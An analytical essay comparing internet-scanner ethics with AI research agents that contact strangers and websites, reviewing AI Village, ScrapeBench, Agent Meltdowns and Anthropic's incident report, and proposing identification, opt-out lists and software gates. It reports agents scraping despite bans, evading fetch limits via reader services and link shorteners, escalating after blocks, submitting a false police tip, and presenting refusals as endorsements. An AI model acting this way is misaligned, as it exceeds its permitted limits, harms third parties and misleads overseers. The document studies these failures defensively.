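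Recognition can also show a site, at most, that a visitor is probably an agent, but not who runs it, what the experiment is for or where to send an opt-out request. It therefore cannot replace self-identification, although it could help sites enforce it. At present, an agent that declares itself risks being blocked, while one that looks like a browser may get in. Marro and colleagues write that many sites already respond to suspected automation with blanket refusals and CAPTCHAs. If sites could reliably recognise undeclared agents, honest research teams would be at less of a disadvantage when they identify themselves.

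A method that detects agents regardless of what they declare could also improve the evidence on compliance, which for scanners comes mostly from those that identified themselves. Researchers could use it to estimate how many agents do not identify themselves, but they would still need another way to find out which of those agents belong to experiments.

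## 2025 and 2026: research agents that reached strangers and live websites

Four experiments from 2025 and 2026 are publicly documented well enough to compare research agents with research scanners. In each, AI agents reached people or websites that had not agreed to take part. The experiments became known only because the researchers published an account or a recipient complained in public, so they are not a random sample.

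### AI Village and the Christmas email

The non-profit Sage has run AI Village since April 1, 2025. In this experiment, AI models from several companies work on open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity or organising an event, and coordinate in a group chat. Each agent has its own computer, an internet connection and a Google account with email. Sage's staff rarely step in, and anyone can follow the agents' work online.

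By November 2025 the agents had begun emailing strangers. Four Claude agents sent about 300 emails to non-governmental organisations and games journalists over two weeks, according to a Sage blog post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (2025). Most of the emails contained factual errors, inventions or possibly lies. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so most of the emails presumably reached nobody. Sage called this lucky but did not yet tell the agents to stop.

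On Christmas Day the agents' goal was to "do random acts of kindness". One of them, running on Claude Opus 4.5, decided to thank famous programmers, including Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and UTF-8, the usual text encoding on the internet. The agent found Pike's email address through code he had contributed on the code-sharing site GitHub, where adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change reveals its author's email address.

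Willison reconstructed the rest from the agent's logs. It sent three thank-you emails in 29 minutes, to Anders Hejlsberg, Guido van Rossum and Pike. It checked Pike's address and the subject line, and confirmed that its "Sent" folder had grown from 58 messages to 59. The log entries that Willison published include no check of whether Pike would want the email. Pike posted the email on social media with a furious reply.

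The email identified its sender more clearly than much of what agents send. The sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5 Model", the signature gave the project's name and web address, and a notice at the end began, "You are interacting with an AI system." Most of the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index have no documented disclosure of this kind.

But the email named neither Sage nor any person there, and its most prominent name was that of another company's product. Willison saw comments from people outraged at Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment. He called the choice of sender's name a bad design. An email that says it is from an AI can therefore still lead people to complain to the wrong organisation.

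The email, as Willison reproduces it, had no opt-out line. Pike could have replied, but according to the notice, Sage publishes all conversations with the agent by default, so he would have had to object in public. A reply might also have gone unread. Adam Binksmith, Sage's director and one of the Village's creators, writes in *How the AI Village works* that the current agents often do not read incoming email or act on it. Blocking agentvillage.org, the domain the agents shared, was probably the most reliable way to refuse, but a recipient could do that only after the first message.

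Willison thought the experiment was an interesting test of the models. But he objected that it wasted the time of people who had nothing to do with it, and that Sage let agents send unsolicited email without human review. He thought Sage's earlier post had missed the point by dwelling on the agents' mistakes. He argued that only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time.

Better identification would not have met this objection. Pike knew that an AI had written to him, and that was a large part of what angered him. A rate limit would not have helped much either, since the agent sent only about one email every 15 minutes.

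Binksmith replied to Willison that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so his team had not really worked out what to do about it. The team had now added an instruction to the agents' prompt not to send unsolicited emails, and he conceded that it should probably have done so when the agents first wrote to organisations. He still thought the emails had wasted very little time. Hawking reported in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'* that Binksmith also defended watching how agents pursue open-ended goals as valuable and important. Even if he is right, the benefit goes to researchers and their readers rather than to the recipients, who have to deal with the emails.

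An instruction is a weak limit because the agent may ignore or forget it. Willison at first thought Sage should have disabled the email accounts instead, but then realised that an agent with a browser could open a free account elsewhere. Sage would still have to tell the agents not to send email.

Sage later introduced a stronger check. Before an agent contacts a real person or posts on a website meant for people, it must submit the recipient and the text through a tool called "request outreach approval", and a member of the team approves or rejects the message. According to Binksmith, the team approves only messages that should provide "substantial value" to the recipient. The team set this standard because agents often overestimated how much people would value hearing from them, or did not consider it at all.

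This criterion is much closer to Willison's position than to Binksmith's first defence, because it depends on what the recipient gains instead of what the researchers learn. One person could also have reviewed the 300 emails of 2025, which came to about 30 per working day, whereas nobody could approve the probes in an internet-wide scan one by one.

The check has gaps, however. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who have contacted them, or to write to AI systems outside the Village. An outside AI system usually has an owner who pays for its computing time, so messages to it can affect people who never agreed to take part. When the team rejects a message, the agent only receives a prompt not to send it. The people who judge the value of each message also run the experiment and want to see what the agents can do.

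Because the Village's logs are public, Willison, who had no connection with the project, could find out within a day which agent had written to Pike, where it had got the address and what goal it was pursuing. Few operators who receive a probe or a web request could learn as much about its sender.

### ScrapeBench: what agents do when a site forbids scraping

Unlike a person's inbox, a website has a standard place to refuse contact in advance. *SCRAPEBENCH* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested whether AI agents respect a site's prohibition on scraping, the automated collection of its content.

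The team started with the 3,000 most visited websites in a list based on Google's Chrome browser. It removed adult sites, sites mainly in languages other than English and sites it could not reach from the United States. It then read the robots.txt files and terms of service of the remaining 1,895, using a language model to label the terms and checking a sample by hand. It counted 1,626 sites as prohibiting scraping and 269 as having no explicit ban. Of the sites with a ban, 1,024 (63%) had it only in their terms of service, so a program that checked only robots.txt would have missed it.

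The researchers asked six models, most of them current in early 2026, to scrape the landing page of each site. The agent had one tool, which fetched a web address, and could use it up to five times. The team recorded a violation if the agent fetched any ordinary page from a site with a ban. Reading the terms or robots.txt did not count.

The team varied the prompt in eight ways. The neutral version contained only the task. Others added a reminder, links to the site's rules or the full text of the rules. The strongest combined the text with a warning that breaking the rules might be illegal, while a hostile version told the agent to ignore them. The share of prohibited sites that each agent left alone changed greatly with the prompt:

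| Model | Neutral prompt | Links to the rules | Text of the rules and legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0% | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Near 0% | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Near 0% | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Near 0% | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 11% | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | Near 0% | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |

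Under the hostile prompt, Claude refused to scrape 99.7% of the sites that had a ban, but it also refused 98.5% of those that had none, so it was probably reacting to the wording of the request rather than to the sites' rules.

Agents also often broke rules they had opened. When the prompt included links, GPT-5.2 fetched robots.txt every time and the terms 83% of the time, yet it left only 14% of the prohibited sites alone. Imperial and colleagues examined a sample of violations. In almost 70% of the cases where the agent gave a reason, it had found no ban in robots.txt and had disregarded the terms. In another 18.5%, it had misread the terms as allowing the visit. A research team therefore cannot promise that its agent honours exclusion just because the agent reads the relevant files.

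There are some reasons to treat the exact rates with caution:

- The team used a broad definition of a ban. It included terms that forbid copying or reproducing content without mentioning bots, and robots.txt files that block only one named AI crawler. A single visit to a landing page may not break all of these rules, and the team does not claim that any visit was illegal.
- Some of the links in the prompts led to the wrong page. In two of the four logs that the team published in full, the supposed terms of service were a Microsoft page about recycling and a page about congressional hearings on the site of the US National Institutes of Health.
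- Eight prompts on 1,895 sites should produce 15,160 trials per model, each with at least one request to the model. The team's cost figures list only 3,464 requests to Kimi and 5,340 to Grok, so those two results may rest on fewer trials.

None of this would explain why five models had rates near zero under the neutral prompt, the one closest to how people ordinarily give an agent a task.

For comparison, the team recruited 180 people in the United States and asked each of them to decide whether to scrape each of 15 sites. Under the neutral prompt, they left 48.9% of the prohibited sites alone, a far higher rate than the AI agents', although the paper's abstract describes human compliance as "comparable" to that of AI agents. With the legal warning, human compliance rose to 65.1%, about the same as for the middle-ranking models.

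Much of this compliance was general caution, however. Under the neutral prompt, people also refused 38.9% of the sites that had no ban, only ten percentage points less than for prohibited sites. Claude distinguished between them much better when the prompt contained the text of the rules, refusing 83.6% of the prohibited sites and 8.2% of the sites without a ban. An agent can therefore be more discriminating than an untrained person, but only if the research team includes the rules in its prompt.

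### How the ScrapeBench team treated the sites

The agents in this study sent requests to live websites, so the team's own conduct is a test of the scanning model. Imperial and colleagues took precautions that a scanner operator would recognise. Their tool identified itself with the user-agent string "AcademicResearchBot/1.0" and waited two seconds between requests. They limited every trial to five fetches and did not publish the landing pages that the agents collected.

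These limits kept the load low. Even if all six models had tried all eight prompts on a site, the tool would have made at most 240 fetches for it, and the sites were among the most visited in the world.

The identification was less complete, because the user-agent string contains a name but no institution, web address or email address. The team explained that the name would let operators attribute the traffic and block it. Blocking by name would work, but an operator who wanted to complain would have had to trace the request's IP address. The scanning practices of 2013 already called for a web page and a DNS entry that explain who is responsible, and a developer can link to such a page in the user-agent string.

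The team's treatment of refusals is harder to defend. It counted 1,626 sites that had prohibited scraping before the experiment began, and it sent agents to all of them. In the hostile condition, it also instructed the agents to ignore the sites' rules. This is like running an internet-wide scan and probing the networks on the exclusion list to see what happens.

To measure compliance, a study must leave the agent free to disobey, but it can do that without sending the agent to the real site. In the human part of the study, the "scrape" button only displayed a saved copy of the page, so no website received automated traffic. The team could have served saved pages to the agents too. This would have been less realistic, because an agent may ask for a page that nobody saved, but the task required only the landing page, and the team could have saved the rules with it.

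The two parts of the study also had different oversight. The Hebrew University's ethics board approved the part with human participants, who did not use live websites. They gave consent, were paid and learned the study's purpose afterwards. For the part in which agents used live websites, the ethics statement lists technical precautions but does not mention an ethics board.

### How outside readers hide a research agent

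GPT-5.2 also undid part of the identification by fetching content from 409 of the 1,895 sites (21.6%) through outside services instead of directly. One such service, r.jina.ai, downloads a web page for a user and returns it as plain text. Only 2.6% of the websites had first blocked the agent, so blocking does not explain most of the indirect fetching.

Suppose the agent wants a page on shop.example. With a reader service, the request takes the following route:

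1. The agent asks the team's tool to fetch an address at the reader service, with the address of the shop's page attached.
2. The tool sends the request to the reader service, labelled "AcademicResearchBot/1.0".
3. The reader service sends a new request to the shop from its own machine, with whatever name it normally uses.
4. The reader service returns the text to the tool, which passes it to the agent.

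The research label reaches only the reader service. The shop's log shows a visit from that service, and the owner cannot tell that an experiment caused it. Blocking "AcademicResearchBot" has no effect, and any complaint goes to a company that has no part in the study. To keep the experiment out, the owner would have to block everyone who uses the reader. If the service answers from a saved copy, the shop may receive no request at all.

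A Web Bot Auth signature would not solve this, because it would cover the agent's request to the reader service but not the separate request that the shop receives.

The limits on activity also become less certain, because the team controls how often its tool contacts the reader service but not how many requests the service then sends to the shop. Imperial and colleagues disclosed the detours and said they had counted them in the same way as direct visits. They do not report changing the tool. Restricting it to addresses on the site under test would have been a simple change, though the agent would then have lost access to legitimate pages that a company keeps on another domain.

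A ZMap scan does not have this problem because the program sends every probe itself and cannot switch on its own to another company's machine partway through. A research team that wants its agent to remain identifiable has to control how every request is routed as well as how it is labeled.

### Agent Meltdowns: a missing file and campus security

An agent can also leave the site it was meant to visit. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when an ordinary error, such as a missing file, stops them from finishing a task. They write in their ethics statement that they kept the tasks harmless and used no malicious prompts, but that the agents' behaviour sometimes had serious real-world effects.

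They refer to an incident that happened while they were setting up the study. An agent running on GPT-5.2 had to open a text file on a researcher's website. The file did not exist, and the agent received an error saying so. It could have reported this and stopped. Instead it did the following:

- It wrote a program to guess variations of the web address, and collected the site's robots.txt and its site map.
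- It turned to search engines, which temporarily blocked it, and to an archive of old web pages.
- It found the researcher's GitHub account, wrote another program to collect every text file there, and read them all.

One of those files contained a well-known set of AI safety test questions, including requests for instructions on how to make a biological weapon. The material triggered an alarm on the OpenAI account the agent was using. OpenAI blocked the account and notified the account's billing contact, and the university's administration and campus security eventually became involved.

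The agent apparently looked for clues in robots.txt, since the pages listed there as off limits may lead to a hidden file. The search engines' temporary block was a more direct refusal, and the agent responded by looking elsewhere. Neither behavior fits the model of a visitor that leaves when it learns of a refusal.

Jha and colleagues do not mention a research user-agent string, a contact page or an opt-out in their ethics statement. For the main study, they chose ten researchers with public websites, and they do not mention asking their permission. They relied instead on copying the researchers' home pages into the test environment, so that the agents' traffic would not reach the real pages, and on removing identifying details from everything they published. But the agents could still reach the rest of the internet, including the researchers' profiles on other sites.

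The team said it left the internet open because it lacked the resources to host a full copy and did not want to fill sites such as GitHub and LinkedIn with profiles of invented people. Avoiding invented profiles showed some concern for third parties, but it shifted the burden from the operators of those sites to the ten researchers.

After the incident, the team removed the website from its list of targets. This protected one person from a repeat, but the agent had found the file that caused the problem on GitHub, and it could have found something similar by starting from almost any site. A scanner can skip an excluded address, but an agent that chooses its own route still has many other ways to reach the same person after the starting point is removed.

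The paper's peer reviewers then prompted a broader check, in which the team audited every outbound network connection in the runs where agents had misbehaved. The team found that the agents had most often visited GitHub, Bing and Archive.org, and had not contacted any third party without authorisation.

That last result is largely due to giving the agents an email tool that only simulated sending. In one run, an agent found a site owner's email address in a CV and used the tool to ask for a missing dataset. With a working email account like those in AI Village, the agent would have sent the owner an unsolicited message. The simulation let the researchers observe this without involving the owner.

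The audit was worthwhile, but the reviewers asked for it only after the agents had run, when it was too late to prevent unwanted emails. It could establish that nobody had received one, but if it had found a problem, the team could only have apologised.

When Jha and colleagues released their code, they turned outbound connections off by default and used their own websites as targets instead of the researchers' pages. These changes protect third parties far better than removing one site, because they work however the agent behaves. They also make the study somewhat less realistic. An agent with no internet connection cannot go from a home page to GitHub, so anyone who repeats the study with the default settings will probably miss some of the behaviour the team set out to measure.

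### Anthropic's report and the false police tip

AI companies run similar experiments on a larger scale when they test their own models. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published an account of what some of its Claude models had done on real websites during tests and everyday use inside the company. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) divides the cases into four groups:

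- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- Claude used link-shortening services to avoid limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is reasonable, but it makes most of the cases hard for outsiders to check.

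On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. The model filled in a form on the page and indicated that it might know something about one of the murders.

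The form did not reveal its true sender. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes the model as posing as a person who might have information. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, and they then found it in the site's records. It had been marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

The police also had no practical chance to refuse. Anthropic's test picked pages at random, so nobody at the department could have expected a visit. It is also hard to see what robots.txt rule they should have published in advance, since inventing evidence about a murder is clearly wrong without one. The experimenters could have foreseen the risk more easily than the police. An agent that performs tasks on random pages will eventually reach a form for reporting a crime, an emergency or an illness, and the experimenters could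 have listed such sites for it to skip without waiting for anyone to opt out.

Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests*, reports that the tip came to light two months after the model sent it. Anthropic notified the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the submission, which suggests that about three weeks passed between discovery and notification.

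The delay weakens any promise to stop when asked. The police could not ask because they did not know an experiment had reached them, and for two months Anthropic apparently did not know either. If an investigator had taken the tip seriously, the department might have spent weeks on it before anyone could explain what it was. Pike, by contrast, could see at once that an AI had written to him, and Willison published the agent's logs the next day.

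Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact, and considers them much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September. The outcome of the police tip supports this, but the tip did little harm because the website handled it as spam, not because of the test's design. AI Village was similarly lucky in 2025, when most of its agents' emails went to addresses that did not exist.

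In at least one other case, an agent exceeded a limit on its activity. Fortune reports that a Claude model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around restrictions when it cannot finish a task as given. The agent in the study by Jha and colleagues did much the same when it could not find its text file.

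The link-shortening cases show that a persistent agent can also get around limits built into software. A short link hides the address it leads to, so it can get past a tool that checks each address before fetching it. Researchers who restrict an agent to certain sites would need to check both the address the agent supplies and the one the request finally reaches.

Anthropic notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It said it was changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely. It also cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* and Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*.

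Of all the changes the four teams made, suspending live web access in evaluations has the widest effect, because a model without that access cannot send a false tip. However, the suspension does not cover everyday internal use, where some of the actions in Anthropic's report took place and where employees may still need Claude to visit real websites.

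## What carries over from a scanner to a research agent

Cutting off live access protects third parties well, but researchers cannot answer every question about agents in a sealed test environment. A team that needs live access could adopt the three commitments that scanner operators make, which are to identify themselves, honor opt-out requests and limit their activity. All three are possible for an agent, but each takes more work than it does for a scanner.

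### Whom the name has to reach

A scanner can identify itself with a single reverse DNS record, which covers every probe from an address. Only the few operators who investigate a log entry look it up.

A research agent needs to give its name in every medium it uses. A website's software can read a user-agent string or a signature, but the recipient of an email sees only the sender's name and the text, and forum readers see the account name. If a team labels only its agent's web requests, the agent will be anonymous to most of the people it writes to.

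The label should identify the sender as an AI system in an experiment, name the responsible institution and explain how to refuse further contact. Saying only "I am an AI" leaves out the experiment, the institution and the way to opt out. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, reproduces an email from an agent that introduced itself as an autonomous Claude instance. It had 24 hours to increase the money in a digital wallet from $4.75 to $10. Its rules forbade it to claim to be human or to use its operator's identity. The second rule prevents impersonation, but a research team that adopted it would still have to make sure that each message named someone responsible.

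*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier. If an agent splits a task among sub-agents, the identifier could link their actions to the original agent, even across several websites. A laboratory could put the same identifier in its agent's emails, account profiles and web requests, so that it can trace a complaint about any of them to the right copy.

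### What a label does to the results

ZMap's fixed packet mark made no significant difference to how many machines answered. However, Durumeric and colleagues found that adding certain TCP options to a bare SYN raised the share of web servers that answered by 1.5% to 2.0%. Both effects are small because most machines answer by fixed rules.

Labels can affect an agent's results much more than a scanner's. A website may block a labelled agent, and a person may ignore an AI's message or answer it differently. How much this matters depends on the research question. If researchers want to know how well an agent fills in a booking form, the label matters only if the site blocks the agent, which they can check by running labelled and unlabelled agents on their own copy of the site. If they want to know how often organisations accept an agent's proposals, the label will probably change the result,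 but the new result is the correct one for agents that disclose what they are.

Identifying the agent as an AI would ruin a study of whether strangers notice they are dealing with one. Researchers running such a study would have to recruit participants or justify the deception in some other way.

The team's software can add the label after the model has finished writing, so the agent's own behaviour need not change.

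### Excluding a person instead of a number

ZMap's exclusion list works because each IP address is a number that either falls in an excluded range or does not. A person may have a work address, a private address, a GitHub account and a contact form on a website, and excluding one of these leaves the others open to contact.

Organisations have the same problem. AI Village's blog post about its agents' November emails, *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, describes how several Claude agents promoted a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. Two of them wrote to the NGO Heifer International and received separate refusals from different staff members. An opt-out list of individual email addresses would have recorded those staff members as unrelated recipients.

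The agents then presented the refusals as an endorsement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed Heifer had reviewed the tool and told the other agents this was "social proof". Later emails claimed that Heifer had validated or even adopted the tool. Claude Opus 4.1 repeated the claim although its notes recorded the refusal. When someone writes to a scanning team to opt out, a person reads the message and edits the list. A research team should handle refusals the same way, because an agent that manages its own mailbox may misread them.

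An agent's notes are also a poor place to store opt-out requests. According to AI Village's FAQ, its agents save what they want to remember about every 40 actions, and shorten their notes when they get too long. The agents sometimes forget important things, such as having a Twitter account, and could forget an opt-out request in the same way.

Putting the exclusion list in the prompt has a different weakness, which is that the agent would probably rely on that copy and miss anyone who opted out later. This is suggested by a test that used a site's rules instead of an exclusion list. When Imperial and colleagues pasted the rules into the prompt along with links to the live versions and a legal warning, Claude opened robots.txt in only 1.6% of trials, compared with 100% when it had only the links.

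An agent may break a rule even when its prompt contains a complete and current version of it. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 requests designed to make it break a policy. Without the policy in its prompt, the agent carried out a forbidden action in more than 98% of trials. With the policy, it still did so in 13% to 15%, and it refused about 9% of legitimate requests. Ordinary research tasks would probably cause fewer violations than an attacker's requests, but a team that promises to honour exclusions needs a more dependable safeguard than a rule in the prompt.

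### A check outside the model

ZMap's code checks the exclusion list before sending a packet. The equivalent for an agent is a gate, which is software between the model and the outside world. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026), a gate reads the proposed action and the current records, then either allows the action or rejects it with a reason. It does not use a language model to decide, so the same action and records always produce the same result.

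Suppose a shopkeeper has opted out by writing from owner@shop.example, and the agent later finds orders@shop.example on the shop's website. The check could work as follows:

1. The agent proposes an email to orders@shop.example, and the software holds it.
2. The software resolves the recipient. It collects every address on the message, including hidden copies, and looks up who each one belongs to. Its records show that both addresses belong to the same shop.
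3. It looks for the shop in the current exclusion list and finds the opt-out.
4. It stops the email and tells the agent why. If it had found no match, it would have sent exactly the message it had checked.
5. It logs the proposed message, the decision and the version of the list it used.

Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin add human approval between the check and the action, then a second check that nothing has changed since the approval. They list email among the actions that need a person's approval every time.

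Parts of this already exist as commercial products. Nylas' *Set policies on an AI agent inbox*, documentation from a company that sells email software, describes a rule that checks all recipients, including hidden ones, before a message leaves the platform. Non-engineers can update the list of blocked domains. Nylas also offers a trial mode that shows who would receive a message without sending it, so a team could test its list before an experiment.

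Studies of simulated customer service suggest that gates work much better than instructions alone. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turned written policies into software rules. The share of an agent's record changes that broke the rules fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in an airline test and from 30.8% to 6.9% in a retail test. The gate relies on the results of real actions and on what the user says, never on the agent's own claims. This matters for exclusion because an agent should not be able to get past the list by claiming that a recipient has agreed.

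*LeanGuard* (2026) describes a gate that also uses the history of past actions. A team would need that history to count messages to the same person. Across five models, agents without the gate made at least 33 calls that the policy forbade, and agents with it made none. In all these tests, the agents had a fixed set of tools and orderly records, both of which an agent on the live web lacks.

### How the check can fail

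The second step, resolving the recipient, is the weakest. If the records do not connect the shop's two addresses, the email goes out. Excluding everything at shop.example would work here, but a team cannot exclude every Gmail user because one of them has opted out. When a match is uncertain, the software can hold the message for a person to decide.

The agent may also send messages by a route that the gate does not cover. The AI Village agents used Gmail's ordinary web page, where the software running the agent receives instructions such as "click at these coordinates", which do not identify the email's recipient. The browser check that Marro and colleagues propose would not solve this, because it enforces a site's rules rather than the team's exclusion list. A research team could instead give the agent a dedicated email tool that checks the list, and block other mail services on the network.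 The team would also have to cover contact forms and public posts. This is difficult if the agents can install any application, as they can in AI Village.

Badly written rules can also block legitimate work. When Yu and colleagues used a language model to translate "authenticate the user before any action" into software, the result blocked the lookups the agent needed to authenticate the user. Reddy and colleagues found that one of their four gates was right in all 161 of its rejections, while another was right in only 5% of its rejections. A team therefore has to test whether its gate lets permitted messages through as well as whether it stops forbidden ones.

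The team also has to decide what happens when the check on the agent's actions crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the action proceed, so that a software error does not stop useful work. *LeanGuard* blocks it instead. Blocking is clearly better for messages to strangers, because a delayed email does the experiment little harm and the team cannot take back an email that a stranger has read.

Even a correct recipient check doesn't examine the message's content, so the false claims about Heifer would have passed any gate that checked only addresses. Yu and colleagues likewise limit their gate to actions and exclude policies about what an agent may say.

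### Limits on messages, posts, accounts and people

A limit on packets per second is meaningful for a simple scan because the packets are nearly identical and go out in random order. But an agent chooses whom to contact, and it may choose badly. After writing to three famous programmers on Christmas Day, the AI Village agent considered contacting Brendan Eich, Linus Torvalds and Ken Thompson, according to the log Willison published.

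Agents in unrelated projects may well choose the same people, because their models learned from similar text. Schneier supposes that models learn from their training data that he is someone to write to about security problems. *AI agents are now emailing researchers on their own*, in Tom's Guide, reports that agents have also been contacting people who study AI. A prominent person could receive a lot of email even if each project sends only a little.

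Limits designed for email services are far too high to prevent this. Nylas' default is 50 messages an hour for each account. The four Claude agents in AI Village sent roughly 30 emails per working day between them, so they would probably never have reached that limit.

A research team would need to count several things:

| Limit | What it controls | Gap if used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per person | Repeated emails to the same recipient | The agent can write once to thousands of people |
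| Total people reached | The number of strangers affected | The agent can write to the same few people many times |
| Public posts | Clutter on forums and shared projects | Private messages |
| New accounts | Fresh accounts that avoid a block or another limit | Activity from existing accounts |

One limit is not enough. A limit on email, for example, would not have stopped what AI Village's agents did in March 2026, after the organisers told them to interact with AI agents elsewhere. Within 30 minutes, the Village's agents had created three public code repositories, added themselves to several directories and opened more than 20 issues, or public requests, on other people's projects, according to AI Digest, the site that hosts the Village.

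Willison (2026) describes another experiment in which an agent dealt with suppliers and the police. When it made a mistake in an order, it often sent a supplier several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY". A limit on how many people the agent could contact would not have prevented these emails, because the supplier was already a contact.

The limits also have to cover all copies of an agent together, because a limit of 20 emails per copy still allows 15 copies to send 300. A team also can't reliably predict the volume from a trial with one model. AI Village reports that the four Claude agents attempted 300 emails between them, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven each and o3 sent none.

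### The first contact

Scanners and agents both usually make first contact before the recipient can opt out. A scanner's first contact is one 40-byte packet, which a machine handles automatically, while an agent's email is meant for a person to read.

Suppose an agent sends 300 emails and each recipient spends one minute reading. The minute is an assumption, since some people would delete the message at once and others would write a reply. The total is then:

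300 emails × 1 minute = 300 minutes = 5 hours of strangers' time

Opting out can only prevent later messages, so even if all 300 people opted out and the team honoured every request, those people would still have spent the five hours.

Five hours is too high an estimate for AI Village, where only a few dozen emails reached anyone. At a minute each, the recipients probably lost less than an hour in total. A more capable agent that did not invent addresses would have taken up closer to five hours of recipients' time.

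Scans also take up people's time. The ZMap team heard from 145 people over about 200 scans. If each person had spent an hour, that would average about 44 minutes per scan, not counting the time of people who investigated without writing. The AI Village figure is similar, but each scan contacted billions of addresses, while the agents reached a few dozen people.

A team can avoid the first unwanted contact by writing only to people who have opted in. The AI Village agents began building a prototype of an opt-in platform after complaints from the programmers Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, according to the project's own summary, quoted in It's FOSS's report on the Pike email. The drawback for research is that volunteers expect to hear from an agent, so their reactions may differ from those of strangers.

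### Opting out of 100 laboratories

Without a shared exclusion list, the work of opting out grows with the number of projects. If 100 laboratories each plan to send one email to the same person, who wants none of the emails, that person has to refuse each laboratory separately. A shared list would make the first refusal enough, provided that every other laboratory checks the updated list before it writes.

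| | Separate lists | Shared list |
|---|---|---|
| First emails to one person | 100 | 1 |
| Opt-out requests from one person | 100 | 1 |
| Opt-out requests from 1,000 people | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Requests from one person over three years, if exclusions last a year | 300 | 3 |

If each laboratory keeps its own list, the number of opt-out requests is the number of people multiplied by the number of laboratories, whereas with a shared list it depends only on the number of people. The figures for separate lists are an upper limit because few people would hear from all 100 laboratories, though well-known programmers and AI researchers might come closer to that than most.

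The shared column shows a single email, but if ten laboratories write on the same morning, the person may receive ten before anyone can update the list. People who already know about the list could register in advance and receive none. Separate lists could also allow advance registration, but a person would have to find all 100 laboratories first.

The ZMap team objected to shared opt-out lists because IP addresses change hands. That objection is weaker for agents, since people tend to keep an email address for longer. Someone would still have to verify the opt-out requests. A shared list would also be valuable to spammers, because it would contain real people's addresses. To prevent this, a trusted organisation could keep the list private and answer only "yes" or "no" when a laboratory asks about a particular recipient. Chan and colleagues suggest a similar intermediary to hold information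 about who is behind an agent.

The list would protect people only from laboratories that use it. If five of the 100 laboratories did not, someone who opted out could still receive five more emails and would have to refuse each of those laboratories separately.

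## Whether identification and opt-out should replace prior review

One way to get more teams to use a shared exclusion list is to let teams that adopt the scanners' commitments start their experiments without waiting for approval from an ethics or safety body.

### The rule in detail

A workable version of the rule would have to settle four things:

1. It covers research agents that can reach websites, accounts or people outside the research team. It does not cover agents that pose as humans or break into systems, or studies that need review by law.
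2. The agent carries a label in every medium it uses, with the name of the experiment, the responsible institution and a contact address. Software outside the model checks every action against fixed limits and a current exclusion list, which includes sites' published bans as well as direct refusals.
3. Before the start, the team publishes the agent's goal, tools and limits. Someone from the institution's security staff confirms that the label appears, that a test opt-out blocks the next message, and that one command stops every copy of the agent. This person does not judge whether the study is worth doing.
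4. After a breach, the team stops every copy, keeps the logs and tells the people affected. It cannot resume until a review body has approved the experiment.

The ZMap team's practices include no outside check and no penalty. Research agents need an outside check because their exclusion lists are much easier to get wrong than a scanner's, and a penalty because a team that ignored opt-outs could otherwise keep its exemption from prior review.

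A laboratory cannot waive reviews required by law, so an identification and opt-out rule could replace only those that institutions require voluntarily. Many agent experiments seem to get no such review. The ScrapeBench paper, for example, mentions no ethics board for the part of the study that used live websites. For experiments like that one, the rule would add a check where none exists. It would lower the standard only at institutions that already review their agents.

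Three invented experiments show what the rule would allow:

- In a library survey, an agent reads up to five public pages on each of 2,000 library websites to see how many give their opening hours. It does not log in or submit anything.
- In a bug-report study, an agent examines 200 open-source programs and files one report on each project's public tracker.
- In a charity study, an agent emails 500 small charities to offer free help with grant applications, and the researchers measure how well it handles the correspondence.

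All three could qualify. The number of contacts is a poor measure of the burden. The library survey makes the most contacts, up to 10,000 page requests, but takes almost nobody's time. If each charity spends a minute on its email, the charities lose about eight hours in total. If a volunteer needs 15 minutes to check each bug report, the projects lose 50 hours. The one-minute and 15-minute figures are guesses.

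### What institutions require now

No laboratory, university, funder or standards body appears to have proposed or adopted a rule that exempts agent experiments from review in exchange for identification and opt-out. Anyone arguing for such a rule has to draw on two separate literatures, one on internet measurement and one on AI agents.

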